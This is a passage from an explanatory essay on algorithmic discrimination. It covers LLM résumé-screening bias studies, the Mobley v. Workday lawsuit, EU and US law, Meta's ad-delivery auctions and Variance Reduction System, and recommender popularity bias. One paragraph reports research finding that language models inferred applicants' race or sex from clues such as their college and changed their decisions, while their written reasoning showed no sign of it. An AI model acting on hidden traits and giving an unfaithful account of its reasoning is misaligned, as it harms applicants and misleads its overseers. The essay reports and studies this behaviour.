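
Newer tests have given less uniform results. Jiafu An and colleagues, in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They assigned the applicants' identities at random, so any systematic difference in scores had to come from the model. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, and gave Black men lower ones. If an employer had interviewed everyone above a fixed score, the differences would have changed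 an applicant's chances by about one to three percentage points. This isn't directly comparable with "up to 100% of cases", which measures how often a group was disadvantaged and would reach 100% even if a model always scored that group only slightly below another.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found bias in the opposite direction for Black applicants. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate seemed to remove any bias. But when Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The differences favoured Black over white applicants and women over men in every model and scenario where they appeared.

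Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and left clues such as the applicant's college. The models still inferred race or sex and changed their decisions, and their written reasoning showed no sign of it. Amazon's tool had a similar problem with women's colleges, but these models had not been trained to copy Amazon's past hiring. The researchers got better results by finding the patterns of activity inside the models that corresponded to race and sex and neutralising them while the models ran. This brought the differences below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%.

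Companies have since replaced most of the models in these tests, and the results conflict even for models of about the same age, so an employer can't safely assume that its own screener favours or harms a particular group. It would have to test the exact model and instructions it uses, and repeat the test when either changes.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Most applicants cannot run such a test, and many don't know that software has assessed them. The largest attempt to find out through the courts is a lawsuit against Workday, a Californian company whose software includes recruitment tools. More than 11,500 organisations use at least one of its products.

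Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. He is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and his CV shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college. Such a CV might convey race and age to a system that has no field for either. Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that all of them turned him down. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) records his account that one application, sent at 12:55 in the morning, was rejected less than an hour later.

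A long run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that the plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, roughly one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time by chance. Real chances vary widely between people and jobs, so the true share could be much higher. The plaintiffs will need to compare many applicants, which is one reason they want to sue as a group.

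The plaintiffs now allege harm to Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They claim disparate impact, which means that a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination in July 2024 because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed because US law treats an employer's agent as an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that companies delegated part of their hiring to Workday's software.

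No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. So far, courts have ruled on which allegations, if true, would amount to violations of the law, and on who may bring those claims.

| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | Workday's answer | Position in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the decision? | The tools score, rank and screen out applicants | Employers decide, and can switch the tools off or ignore them | A vendor can be liable as the employers' agent |
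| What did the tools learn from? | Employers' existing workforces | Workday disputes this | No finding |
| Do the tools disadvantage protected groups? | Yes | They look only at job qualifications | No finding |
| Can applicants sue together? | Yes, because the same tools assessed them | Most cannot show that the tools scored them | Preliminary approval for the age claim in 2025, now under challenge |

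The allegation about training data links the case to Amazon. The complaint alleges that one tool, the Workday Assessment Connector, learned only from a company's current employees and so built a "homogenous workforce", and that it could detect that an employer disfavoured some group and then recommend fewer of its members. Workday told the court that the Connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI features. A different tool, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. If that description is complete, Candidate Skills Match might not depend on past hiring decisions, although the way it recognises skills could still favour some people's wording over others'.

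In its defence, Workday told HR Dive that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability" and that it tests its products rigorously. Leaving out protected traits does not rule out disparate impact, for the reasons Amazon discovered. Test results would be much better evidence, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, because the company's lawyers had curated the data and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Companies have good reason to want legal advice about their own products, and they might test less if every result could end up in court. But the ruling lets Workday cite its testing in public when the plaintiffs can't check it.

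On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss the claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday had argued that the law could not protect people outside California who had applied for jobs elsewhere. Lin held that it could apply, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that she also held that Workday could be liable under that law even if its customers were not. The ruling could matter to any software company based in the state.

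The same ruling let a disability claim by one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, proceed. She alleges that hiring software can detect proxies for illness, such as medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery, and screen people out because of them. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiff had added it without permission. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists a 6 July decision refusing to let Workday immediately appeal against an earlier ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

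The current dispute is over how many people the case can cover. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on age, which lets people over 40 opt in to a joint claim. She applied a low standard, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) describes as close to a test of plausibility, with a stricter review to follow once both sides had gathered evidence. More than 15,000 people have since joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked for a class action, which could cover millions.

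On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the class action and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. Two companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and each employer configures them for itself. Workday also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silence whether the employer had switched on one of the features (112 employers) or had not (nearly 500).

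That last comparison suggests that something other than the AI features could explain the plaintiffs' experience. But it is a crude comparison, because most applications fail anyway. Even if a tool cut older applicants' chances by a third, most of them would have the same experience of rejection and silence as they would without it. Detecting such an effect would require applicants' ages, scores and outcomes. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery doesn't include it. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

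### Europe's duty to examine the data

The European Union's AI Act classes software that targets job adverts, filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Even if no one has sued, Article 10 requires developers to examine the data they use to train and test such systems for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. Developers must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

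The company that provides the system must examine the data, even if no rejected applicant suspects a problem. In Europe, a provider like Workday could not meet this duty by saying that its customers make the hiring decisions.

Checking data for racial bias requires some information about race, which European data protection law treats as a special category, along with health, religion and sexual orientation. Article 10 therefore allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They first had to establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they had to delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias. Sex and age are not special categories, so Amazon could have checked its tool for bias against women without this exception.

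Amendments in 2026 widened the permission. An employer cannot find out whether its software screens out disabled applicants unless someone records who is disabled, but applicants may reasonably fear what else the employer could do with that record. The amendments also delayed the high-risk rules for employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so the duty to examine training data does not yet bind the companies that sell hiring software.

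A dataset can be complete, free of errors and perfectly representative of a company's past applicants, and still record ten years in which managers preferred men. Once Article 10 applies, its requirement to look for discriminatory bias should expose such a pattern. Developers will still have to decide how many women the software ought to select, and whether deleting a few words counts as an appropriate step.

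### The American dispute over disparate impact

US federal law has no equivalent duty to examine training data, but employers can be liable for the results of their hiring practices. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company whose diploma and test requirements excluded far more Black than white workers and had no demonstrated link to doing the job well. Congress wrote the rule into employment law in 1991. A plaintiff must show that a specific practice causes a disparity, and the employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

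The rule suits software well because it requires no evidence of intent. Lin dismissed the intentional-discrimination claim against Workday, and nobody has suggested that Amazon's engineers wanted to exclude women.

President Trump's administration wants to end federal use of the disparate-impact rule. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop relying on it. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion holding that the federal disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional.

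The constitutional argument is based on equal treatment of individuals. Suppose a screening test passes 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. The gap may come from unequal schools, which the employer did not create and cannot repair. To defend the test, the employer may need an expensive study showing that it predicts performance, and a court may still reject the study. Adjusting the test until the two pass rates match is cheaper and safer. The employer then takes race into account because the government threatens it with liability otherwise. The order describes this as pressure to engage in racial balancing and concludes that the rule conflicts with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Justice Antonin Scalia had raised the same concern in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did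 better.

Defenders of disparate impact reply that the rule does not require equal numbers. An employer can keep a test that predicts good work, however unequal the results, unless a fairer test works as well. They add that replacing a bad test with a better one is different from choosing individuals by race, even if the employer's motive was to stop excluding Black applicants. Li and colleagues' results support this side, because the alternative they describe picked better candidates than the firm's recruiters did and also increased diversity, which is what plaintiffs have to look for under the law. The reply is weaker where the link between a test and good work is hard to prove, because cautious employers may adjust their numbers even though the law would have let them keep the test.

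The Supreme Court has never struck the rule down. In 2015 it upheld disparate-impact claims in housing but warned that courts had to limit them so that they did not push defendants into using racial quotas. The constitutional objection is also weaker for some of the groups in the Workday case. Courts examine official distinctions by race very strictly but accept distinctions by age or disability much more readily, so an argument against racial balancing does not easily apply to a claim on behalf of people over 40.

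A Justice Department opinion can change what federal agencies do, but it can't repeal an act of Congress, and private plaintiffs can sue without the government's agreement. Lin's ruling on the California claims came 13 days after the opinion. The practical loss is in enforcement, because the EEOC can investigate an employer and demand records that an individual applicant would struggle to get. The agency had filed a brief supporting Mobley's theory in 2024.

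State law is also unaffected, and several states have been adding to it. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying that they used an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, which gives employers some incentive to examine their software, but testing doesn't guarantee protection.

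New York City has required annual independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, with fines of up to $1,500 for each day of unlawful use. In December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. Officials had misrouted complaints and only superficially reviewed the audits that employers posted.

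## Job and housing adverts on Facebook

People can't apply for a job they haven't heard of, so some selection happens before any CV reaches a recruiter or a screening tool. An employer who advertises on Facebook chooses the text, the picture, the budget and a target audience, such as all adults in a city. Facebook's owner, Meta, then decides which members of that audience see the advert. Few employers can afford to reach everyone they would hire, so Meta's choice may matter more than their own.

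These two stages are called targeting and delivery, and for years the public argument was about targeting. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that it could buy housing adverts on Facebook that excluded people by "ethnic affinity". In 2019 Facebook settled several lawsuits by agreeing that advertisers for housing, jobs and credit could no longer choose their audience by age, sex or ZIP code. It was still unclear who would see an advert if its buyer excluded nobody.

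### How the auction chooses an audience

Whenever there is space to show a Facebook user an advert, Meta's software holds an auction among all the adverts aimed at that user. The highest bidder does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

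The bid is what the advertiser offers to pay for an action, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will take that action, and the quality score rates the advert's text and images. The advert with the highest total wins. Most advertisers set a budget and let Meta's software bid for them. They never see the individual bids, the predictions or the quality scores.

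Suppose an employer's bid for a click on a warehouse job is 10 and the advert's quality score is 0.05. Going by how people reacted to similar adverts, the software predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. The totals are:

men: 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25

women: 10 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.15

If a rival advert for running shoes scores 0.20 with everybody, the job advert wins the auction only when the viewer is a man. Of 1,000 women in the audience, ten would have clicked on the job advert, but none of them sees it. This can happen even if the predictions are perfectly accurate, and even though 98% of the men who see the advert will ignore it.

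Competing adverts vary in practice, so women are rarely excluded entirely. If the competitors' scores were spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.30, the job advert would win 75% of the auctions for men and 25% for women, turning a two-to-one difference in click rates into a three-to-one difference in who sees the job. The employer could still beat the running-shoe advert for women by bidding more than 15, but just over 7.5 would be enough for men, so the predictions in effect double the price of reaching women.

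This is a sensible way to avoid showing adverts for running shoes to people who don't want them. Meta's moral choice was to use the same formula for jobs and homes. In a statement published by the campaign group Global Witness, a Facebook spokesperson defended the system as an attempt to show people the adverts that would interest them most. David Brody, a civil rights lawyer quoted in The Markup's *Does Facebook Still Sell Discriminatory Ads* (2020), objected that when discrimination has shaped the circumstances of, say, older Black women, the software "misinterprets those circumstances as preferences". It then attributes the same preferences to similar users.

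### Experiments with paired adverts

When the US housing department accused Facebook of discrimination in 2019, the company replied that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system played a part. Outsiders could not see inside Facebook's advert auctions, so for *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of adverts and recorded who saw them.

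The researchers ran two or more adverts at the same time, with the same budget and aimed at the same people. Only the text, picture and link differed. Other advertisers might bid more for women than for men, but that would affect all the adverts equally. If Facebook's software ignored an advert's content, each advert should reach roughly the same mix of people, though not necessarily half men and half women. Because the targeting was the same, it could not explain a large difference in who saw each advert.

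Facebook gives advertisers figures on the gender and location of the people who saw an advert, but not on their race. Ali and colleagues therefore used North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race. They uploaded an audience of white voters from Raleigh, Wilmington and nearby areas, and Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and other places. They could then count a viewer in Raleigh as white and a viewer in Charlotte as Black. For the housing adverts, they repeated the test with the areas reversed, in case people in one city were more interested in a certain kind of home.

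An advert for bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% male, and one for cosmetics reached an audience that was more than 90% female. Few people would object to these differences. The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job, linking each advert to real vacancies. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. The audience for janitor jobs was mostly female and mostly Black.

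The audiences for the housing adverts differed little by sex but clearly by race. Black users made up about 51% of the audience for cheap houses for sale and about 73% for luxury rentals, a pattern that differences in neighbourhood wealth alone would not predict. A control advert that only linked to Google reached an audience that was about 72% Black, so the unusual result was the lower share for cheap houses. The researchers could not tell which features of the adverts caused the difference.

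These differences might have arisen because men and women reacted differently in the first few hours and the software responded. To test this, Ali and colleagues took pictures likely to appeal to men or to women and made them 98% transparent. People saw only a blank white square, but the image file still contained the picture. When the researchers aimed these adverts at all adults in the United States, the "male" squares reached an audience that was about 58% male and the "female" squares one that was about 44% male. Users could not see any difference between the squares, so their reactions could not have caused this gap. In another test the researchers swapped the pictures on the bodybuilding and cosmetics adverts after six and a half hours. Within an hour the audiences had almost reversed, although men and women were clicking at much the same rates as before.

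This is strong evidence that Facebook's software classified each picture and predicted who would respond before anyone had responded. It shows less clearly where those predictions came from. Past clicks are the most likely source, since Facebook said it showed adverts to the people most likely to take the action the advertiser wanted, but the company did not release its training data.

### Price as a separate cause

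The warehouse example assumes that women click less. But Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker had run an advert for careers in science and engineering that reached more men than women, even though women who saw it were more likely to click. They suggested that women were more expensive to reach because other advertisers were competing harder for them.

Ali and colleagues tested this by running one advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male with the smallest budgets and less than 45% male with larger ones, evidently because campaigns with small budgets lost many of the auctions to show adverts to women.

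So Meta could stop predicting clicks for job adverts and still deliver them unequally. Suppose the warehouse advert scored 0.25 with both sexes, while the best rival scored 0.20 with men and 0.30 with women because a cosmetics company was bidding more to reach women. The employer would again reach only men, even though no one had a mistaken view of what women want from work.

### Do the skews reflect qualifications?

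Ali and colleagues tested their own adverts, not a sample of all the job adverts on Facebook, and were careful not to claim that every difference in audience was wrong. An obvious objection is that if more men than women have the licence or training for a job, an advert that reaches more men may just be reaching more qualified people, and US law allows employers to look for those.

Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann addressed this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by comparing adverts for the same kind of job at companies with different workforces. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more were women. Both jobs require much the same qualifications, yet Facebook delivered the Domino's advert to an audience with a larger share of men. The researchers found no such skew on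 LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform can sell job adverts without it. In 2024 they used paired adverts for colleges to test for racial skew in delivery, and found it on Meta's platforms.

Another defence is that adverts have always reached some groups more than others. An employer who bought space in an angling magazine in 1980, for example, would have reached mostly men. Ali and colleagues see three differences. In print, an advertiser could be sure of a broad audience by choosing a newspaper, a woman who wanted to see the jobs advertised to men could buy the angling magazine, and anyone could look through the magazines and complain. A Facebook user doesn't know which adverts she has missed, and she can't correct a prediction that she is "not interested in working at a lumber yard". The employer may not know about the prediction either.

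### The 2022 settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 over housing adverts, and a court approved a settlement six days later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. It also stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that found people who resembled their existing customers. More importantly, Meta agreed to change how it delivered housing adverts, which made it responsible for the part of the process it controlled. In an earlier case, the company had argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads", much as Workday says that employers make the hiring decisions.

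Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an advert with the people who could have seen it. The comparison begins with the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each time a user sees an advert counts as one impression. For any group g, such as women:

eligible ratio = impressions of all adverts shown to g ÷ impressions of all adverts shown to the eligible audience

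delivery ratio = impressions of this advert shown to g ÷ all impressions of this advert

The eligible ratio covers the past 30 days and adverts from every advertiser. The system then adds up the gaps between the two ratios:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, and an advert's delivery ratios are 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Variance here, unlike in statistics, is the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the two sets of ratios to match. In this example, a tenth of impressions would have to move from women to men. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race, using four categories, from surnames and ZIP codes.

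While an advert runs, the system keeps measuring its variance and changes the bids to reduce it. It does this with a multiplier, m:

total value = m × bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The program that chooses whether to raise or lower a bid receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex. It uses these to predict which change would bring the ratios closer together.

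In the warehouse example, a multiplier of 1.6 for women would raise the job advert's total for them to 0.21, enough to beat the running shoes. A multiplier of 0.7 for men would cut its total for them to 0.19, and the advert would not be shown to men either. In a real market with many rivals, the lower multiplier for men would reduce the variance by showing the job to fewer men, without showing it to any more women.

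Meta kept its predictions and corrected their effects afterwards, unlike the researchers who gave the hospital software a new target. This correction also depends on a moral choice about what counts as a fair audience. Under the settlement, an advert is fairly delivered if it reaches the same mix of people as adverts in general. The standard could instead have been the mix of people looking for a home, or equal numbers from each group. Because the eligible audience depends on the advertiser's targeting, a landlord who advertises only in an area where few Black people live could have a variance of zero.

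The two sides agreed on targets in January 2023. These specify what share of housing adverts must stay below a given variance:

| Variance no higher than | Adverts with at least 300 impressions | Adverts with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by sex | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| 5% by sex | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| 10% by estimated race | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| 5% by estimated race | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* says that this was the first time a court had overseen Meta's system for targeting and delivering adverts. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results every four months. Meta had proposed and paid the firm, with the department's consent. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied, so it could redo the arithmetic but had little means of checking the counts.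 It received no information about what the system cost advertisers.

### What the targets leave out

Imana and colleagues found three weaknesses in the terms before they ran a single advert.

The terms count impressions, not people. If an advert appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, its delivery ratios for men and women are both 0.5. If the eligible ratios are also 0.5, the variance is zero.

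Every advert above the minimum size also counts equally towards the targets, however many people see it. Meta may leave 19% of the larger housing adverts above the 10% limit for race, and the terms don't prevent it from choosing the biggest ones. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers looked at 32,867 political adverts from 2024, assuming that spending on housing adverts follows a similar pattern. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. Nobody has shown that Meta has done this, but the share of adverts that comply would not reveal it.

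The third weakness is levelling down, which means making two groups equal by making the better-off group worse off while the other gains nothing. Philosophers of equality have long argued over whether such a change is good in any way, but it plainly does little for someone looking for a flat. The terms don't require an advert to reach at least as many people as it would have without the system.

### Fewer people at a higher price

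To test the Variance Reduction System, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, with the system on for one advert in each pair and off for the other. They switched it on by declaring the advert to be for housing. Leaving a real housing advert undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so they used adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service instead. Each advert ran for a day on a budget of $20, aimed at North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. Half the pairs measured race and half measured sex.

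The system met the settlement's requirements. It reduced the variance by race from above 10% in all 18 comparisons to below 10% in all of them, and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the system.

These figures are partly circular. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the adverts that had used the system. Those adverts were bound to look close to their own average. But adverts for golf and for a hair product marketed to Black women would not normally reach similar audiences. Under the system they did, so the reduction looks real, even if its exact size is uncertain.

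With the system on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer distinct people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. Advertisers paid this extra cost, and Meta did not tell them how the system had changed their bids.

A fall in the number of people reached is not always a sign of levelling down. Suppose that $20 can buy an audience at $10 per thousand men and $20 per thousand women:

| How the $20 is spent | Men reached | Women reached | Total |
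|---|---|---|---|
| On the cheapest audience | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| To reach equal numbers | 667 | 667 | 1,333 |
| Equally on men and women | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

Reaching equal numbers of men and women cuts the total by a third, but 667 women hear of a job that none of them would otherwise have seen. Many people would accept that trade. Levelling down would mean that fewer men saw the advert and still no women did.

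The results for the hair-product advert were worse than the trade-off in the table. In four of six comparisons, both groups (Black and white people, or men and women) saw the advert less often with the system on. In a fifth, one group saw it much less often without a corresponding gain for the other. Six comparisons for one product are weak evidence, especially since the two versions of each advert went to different people and may have faced different competition. The evidence for the overall fall in reach is stronger because it comes from all 36 pairs.

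Imana and colleagues then tried a much simpler method, splitting the $20 into separate $5 campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than the Variance Reduction System did, at a lower cost per person.

That result is surprising, given the arithmetic above. If prices are fixed and both plans spend the whole $20 efficiently, one can reach more women only by reaching fewer men. So if one plan reaches more people in every group, the other was wasting money. The Variance Reduction System may have been paying more than necessary for each person, or showing the advert repeatedly to the same people, which the terms don't discourage. In either case, fairness doesn't account for all of the extra cost.

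Splitting the budget also has problems. As the table shows, equal spending doesn't produce equal audiences when one group costs more to reach. Most advertisers don't know the race of the people they want to reach, and the 2019 settlement stops them from choosing an audience for a housing or job advert by sex, so Meta would have to divide the money for them, using its own estimates. The present system already adjusts delivery by estimated race, but an explicit budget for each race would be more visible, and opponents of disparate-impact law would probably regard it as the plainest form of racial balancing.

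Imana and colleagues suggest another option, which is to let users turn off relevance predictions for job, housing and credit adverts while keeping them for everything else. Ali and colleagues had suggested that platforms show such adverts to a random sample of the target audience, or move them to a separate section that people could search themselves. A job-seeker who can search a list doesn't depend on anyone's guess about what she would click. But people who aren't looking for work wouldn't open the list, and reaching them is one reason employers advertise on Facebook.

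### Job adverts and the end of court oversight

The settlement covered only housing. Meta extended the system voluntarily to adverts for jobs and credit, but without any published targets. Imana and colleagues checked this by declaring their hair-product advert under each heading in turn:

| How the researchers declared the advert | Black share of the audience |
|---|---|
| No special category | 60–65% |
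| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The estimated eligible ratio for Black users was 42%. The system therefore removed most of the gap for housing adverts, which were under court oversight, but rather little of it for job adverts, which were covered by a promise from Meta. One advert shown to three audiences cannot establish how the system treats job adverts in general, and Meta never said that it would apply the same limits to them. Still, the housing targets did not also protect job-seekers.

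Court oversight of the housing targets was due to expire on 27 June 2026. As of early December 2026, neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said whether the system still runs on housing adverts, whether anyone outside the company still checks it, or whether Meta has kept to the old limits. The department has turned against disparate-impact enforcement and seems unlikely to ask for new limits. People who believe they have missed out on housing can still sue under the Fair Housing Act, but they would have to find out which adverts they were not shown.

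### The Dutch and French rulings

In Europe the complaints were about jobs, and the evidence came from experiments like those of Ali and colleagues. Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to run them on Facebook with neutral wording and pictures. The tests covered the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men were 90.9% of those who saw adverts for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women were 78.6% of those who saw adverts for jobs such as preschool teacher.

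These tests did not control for qualifications or separate Meta's predictions from the price of reaching each sex, but Dutch law did not require them to. Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on complaints under the country's equal treatment laws. The claimants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, explain the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Showing job adverts is a service, so Meta's Irish subsidiary must provide it without discriminating. The experiments created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta then had to disprove.

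On 18 February 2025 the Institute ruled that Meta had failed to do so. Meta had accepted that the data its software uses could include a user's sex. It did not refute the claim that this could reinforce stereotypes as the software learned from clicks. The Institute held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its software for stereotyping and to counteract any it finds.

Placing the burden on the company makes a large practical difference. Mobley's lawyers in California have had to work without Workday's bias tests. Under the Dutch approach, outsiders need only enough evidence to raise a serious suspicion, and a company that holds the records but won't use them to explain its results will lose. Meta was in a far better position than Global Witness to show an innocent cause for the unequal results, which weakens the possible objection that this approach makes it too easy to condemn a system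 when such a cause exists.

In October 2026 the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı interviewed Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, for *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Bannor said that some age groups in the experiments had also seen the adverts more often than others, but that the Institute had not found age discrimination. She added that a match between an advert and a user's profile doesn't show that the person is suitable or qualified for the job. Meta had argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

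France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. It decided that Meta's system treats users differently according to sex and that this is indirect discrimination. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports that the watchdog recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France take steps to make job adverts non-discriminatory. It gave them three months, according to Anadolu Ajansı. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that Meta rejected the ruling in early November.

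Meta was free to do that. Neither body can fine a company, and neither ruling has the force of a court judgment. The Dutch Institute cannot compel Facebook to revise its software, although news reports said it had told the company it "must". The rulings are useful mainly because others can cite them as authority in a national court or before a data protection regulator. Bannor called the Dutch ruling a precedent, because it was the first time an equality body in Europe had confirmed that a large technology company owes such a duty of care.

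In a statement that MediaLaws reproduces, Meta said that it doesn't allow advertisers to target job adverts by gender and that it is working with experts on algorithmic fairness. The targeting rule does not address the Dutch or French findings, which concern adverts that nobody had targeted by gender.

Neither Meta nor the two equality bodies appear to have announced any change to the delivery of job adverts in response. Meta already has the data about sex needed for the monitoring that the Dutch ruling calls for. Most Facebook users state their sex in their profiles, and Meta gives advertisers a count of the men and women who saw each advert.

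## Music and book recommendations and under-represented creators

Musicians and writers often have the most to lose from systems that recommend music and books. A listener who never hears of a good singer has plenty of others to enjoy, but the singer may not make a living if streaming services rarely play her to anyone new.

Many of these services use collaborative filtering, which means recommending what similar users chose. The program doesn't need to know how a song sounds or what a book is about. It works from a log like this invented one, where a tick means that a listener has played an artist:

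| Listener | Artist A | Artist B | Artist C | Artist D | Artist E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Cleo | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Dev | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Eva | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |

To find a new artist for Ana, the program measures how similar the other listeners are to her. A simple measure is the number of artists each has in common with her, which is two for Ben and Eva and one for Cleo and Dev. For each artist Ana hasn't played, the program adds up the similarities of the people who have. Artist C scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, D scores 2 and E scores 0, so the program recommends C.

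C wins because more people have played it. D's only listener, Eva, likes everything Ana likes. If the program divided each total by the number of listeners, D would score 2 and C about 1.3. But D's lead would depend on one person, and engineers have good reason to distrust such small samples. Artist E might suit Ana best, but E can't score anything until somebody plays her.

Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend popular items whatever the individual user prefers. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* measured it by running a model from the streaming service Deezer on a collection of Spotify playlists. Songs that were common in the training data received more than their share of recommendations, while many rare songs received none. The Gini coefficient was 0.87, on a scale from 0, where every artist gets the same amount, to 1, where one artist gets everything.

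### How popularity compounds

In the simulation of film recommendations by Mansoury and colleagues, popular films gained ground over 20 rounds. The researchers also gave a short derivation of why this happens. Suppose a log holds N plays of items whose average popularity is P. The program recommends items that are more popular than that by an amount θ, and users accept K of them. After the next update:

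new average popularity = P + K × θ / (N + K)

Adding 250 accepted recommendations with an average popularity of 60 to a log of 1,000 plays with an average of 50 raises the log's average to 52, and the next round starts from there. The derivation assumes that recommendations are always more popular than the log they came from, so it explains how the bias grows but doesn't prove that every recommender has it, although all three methods in the simulation did.

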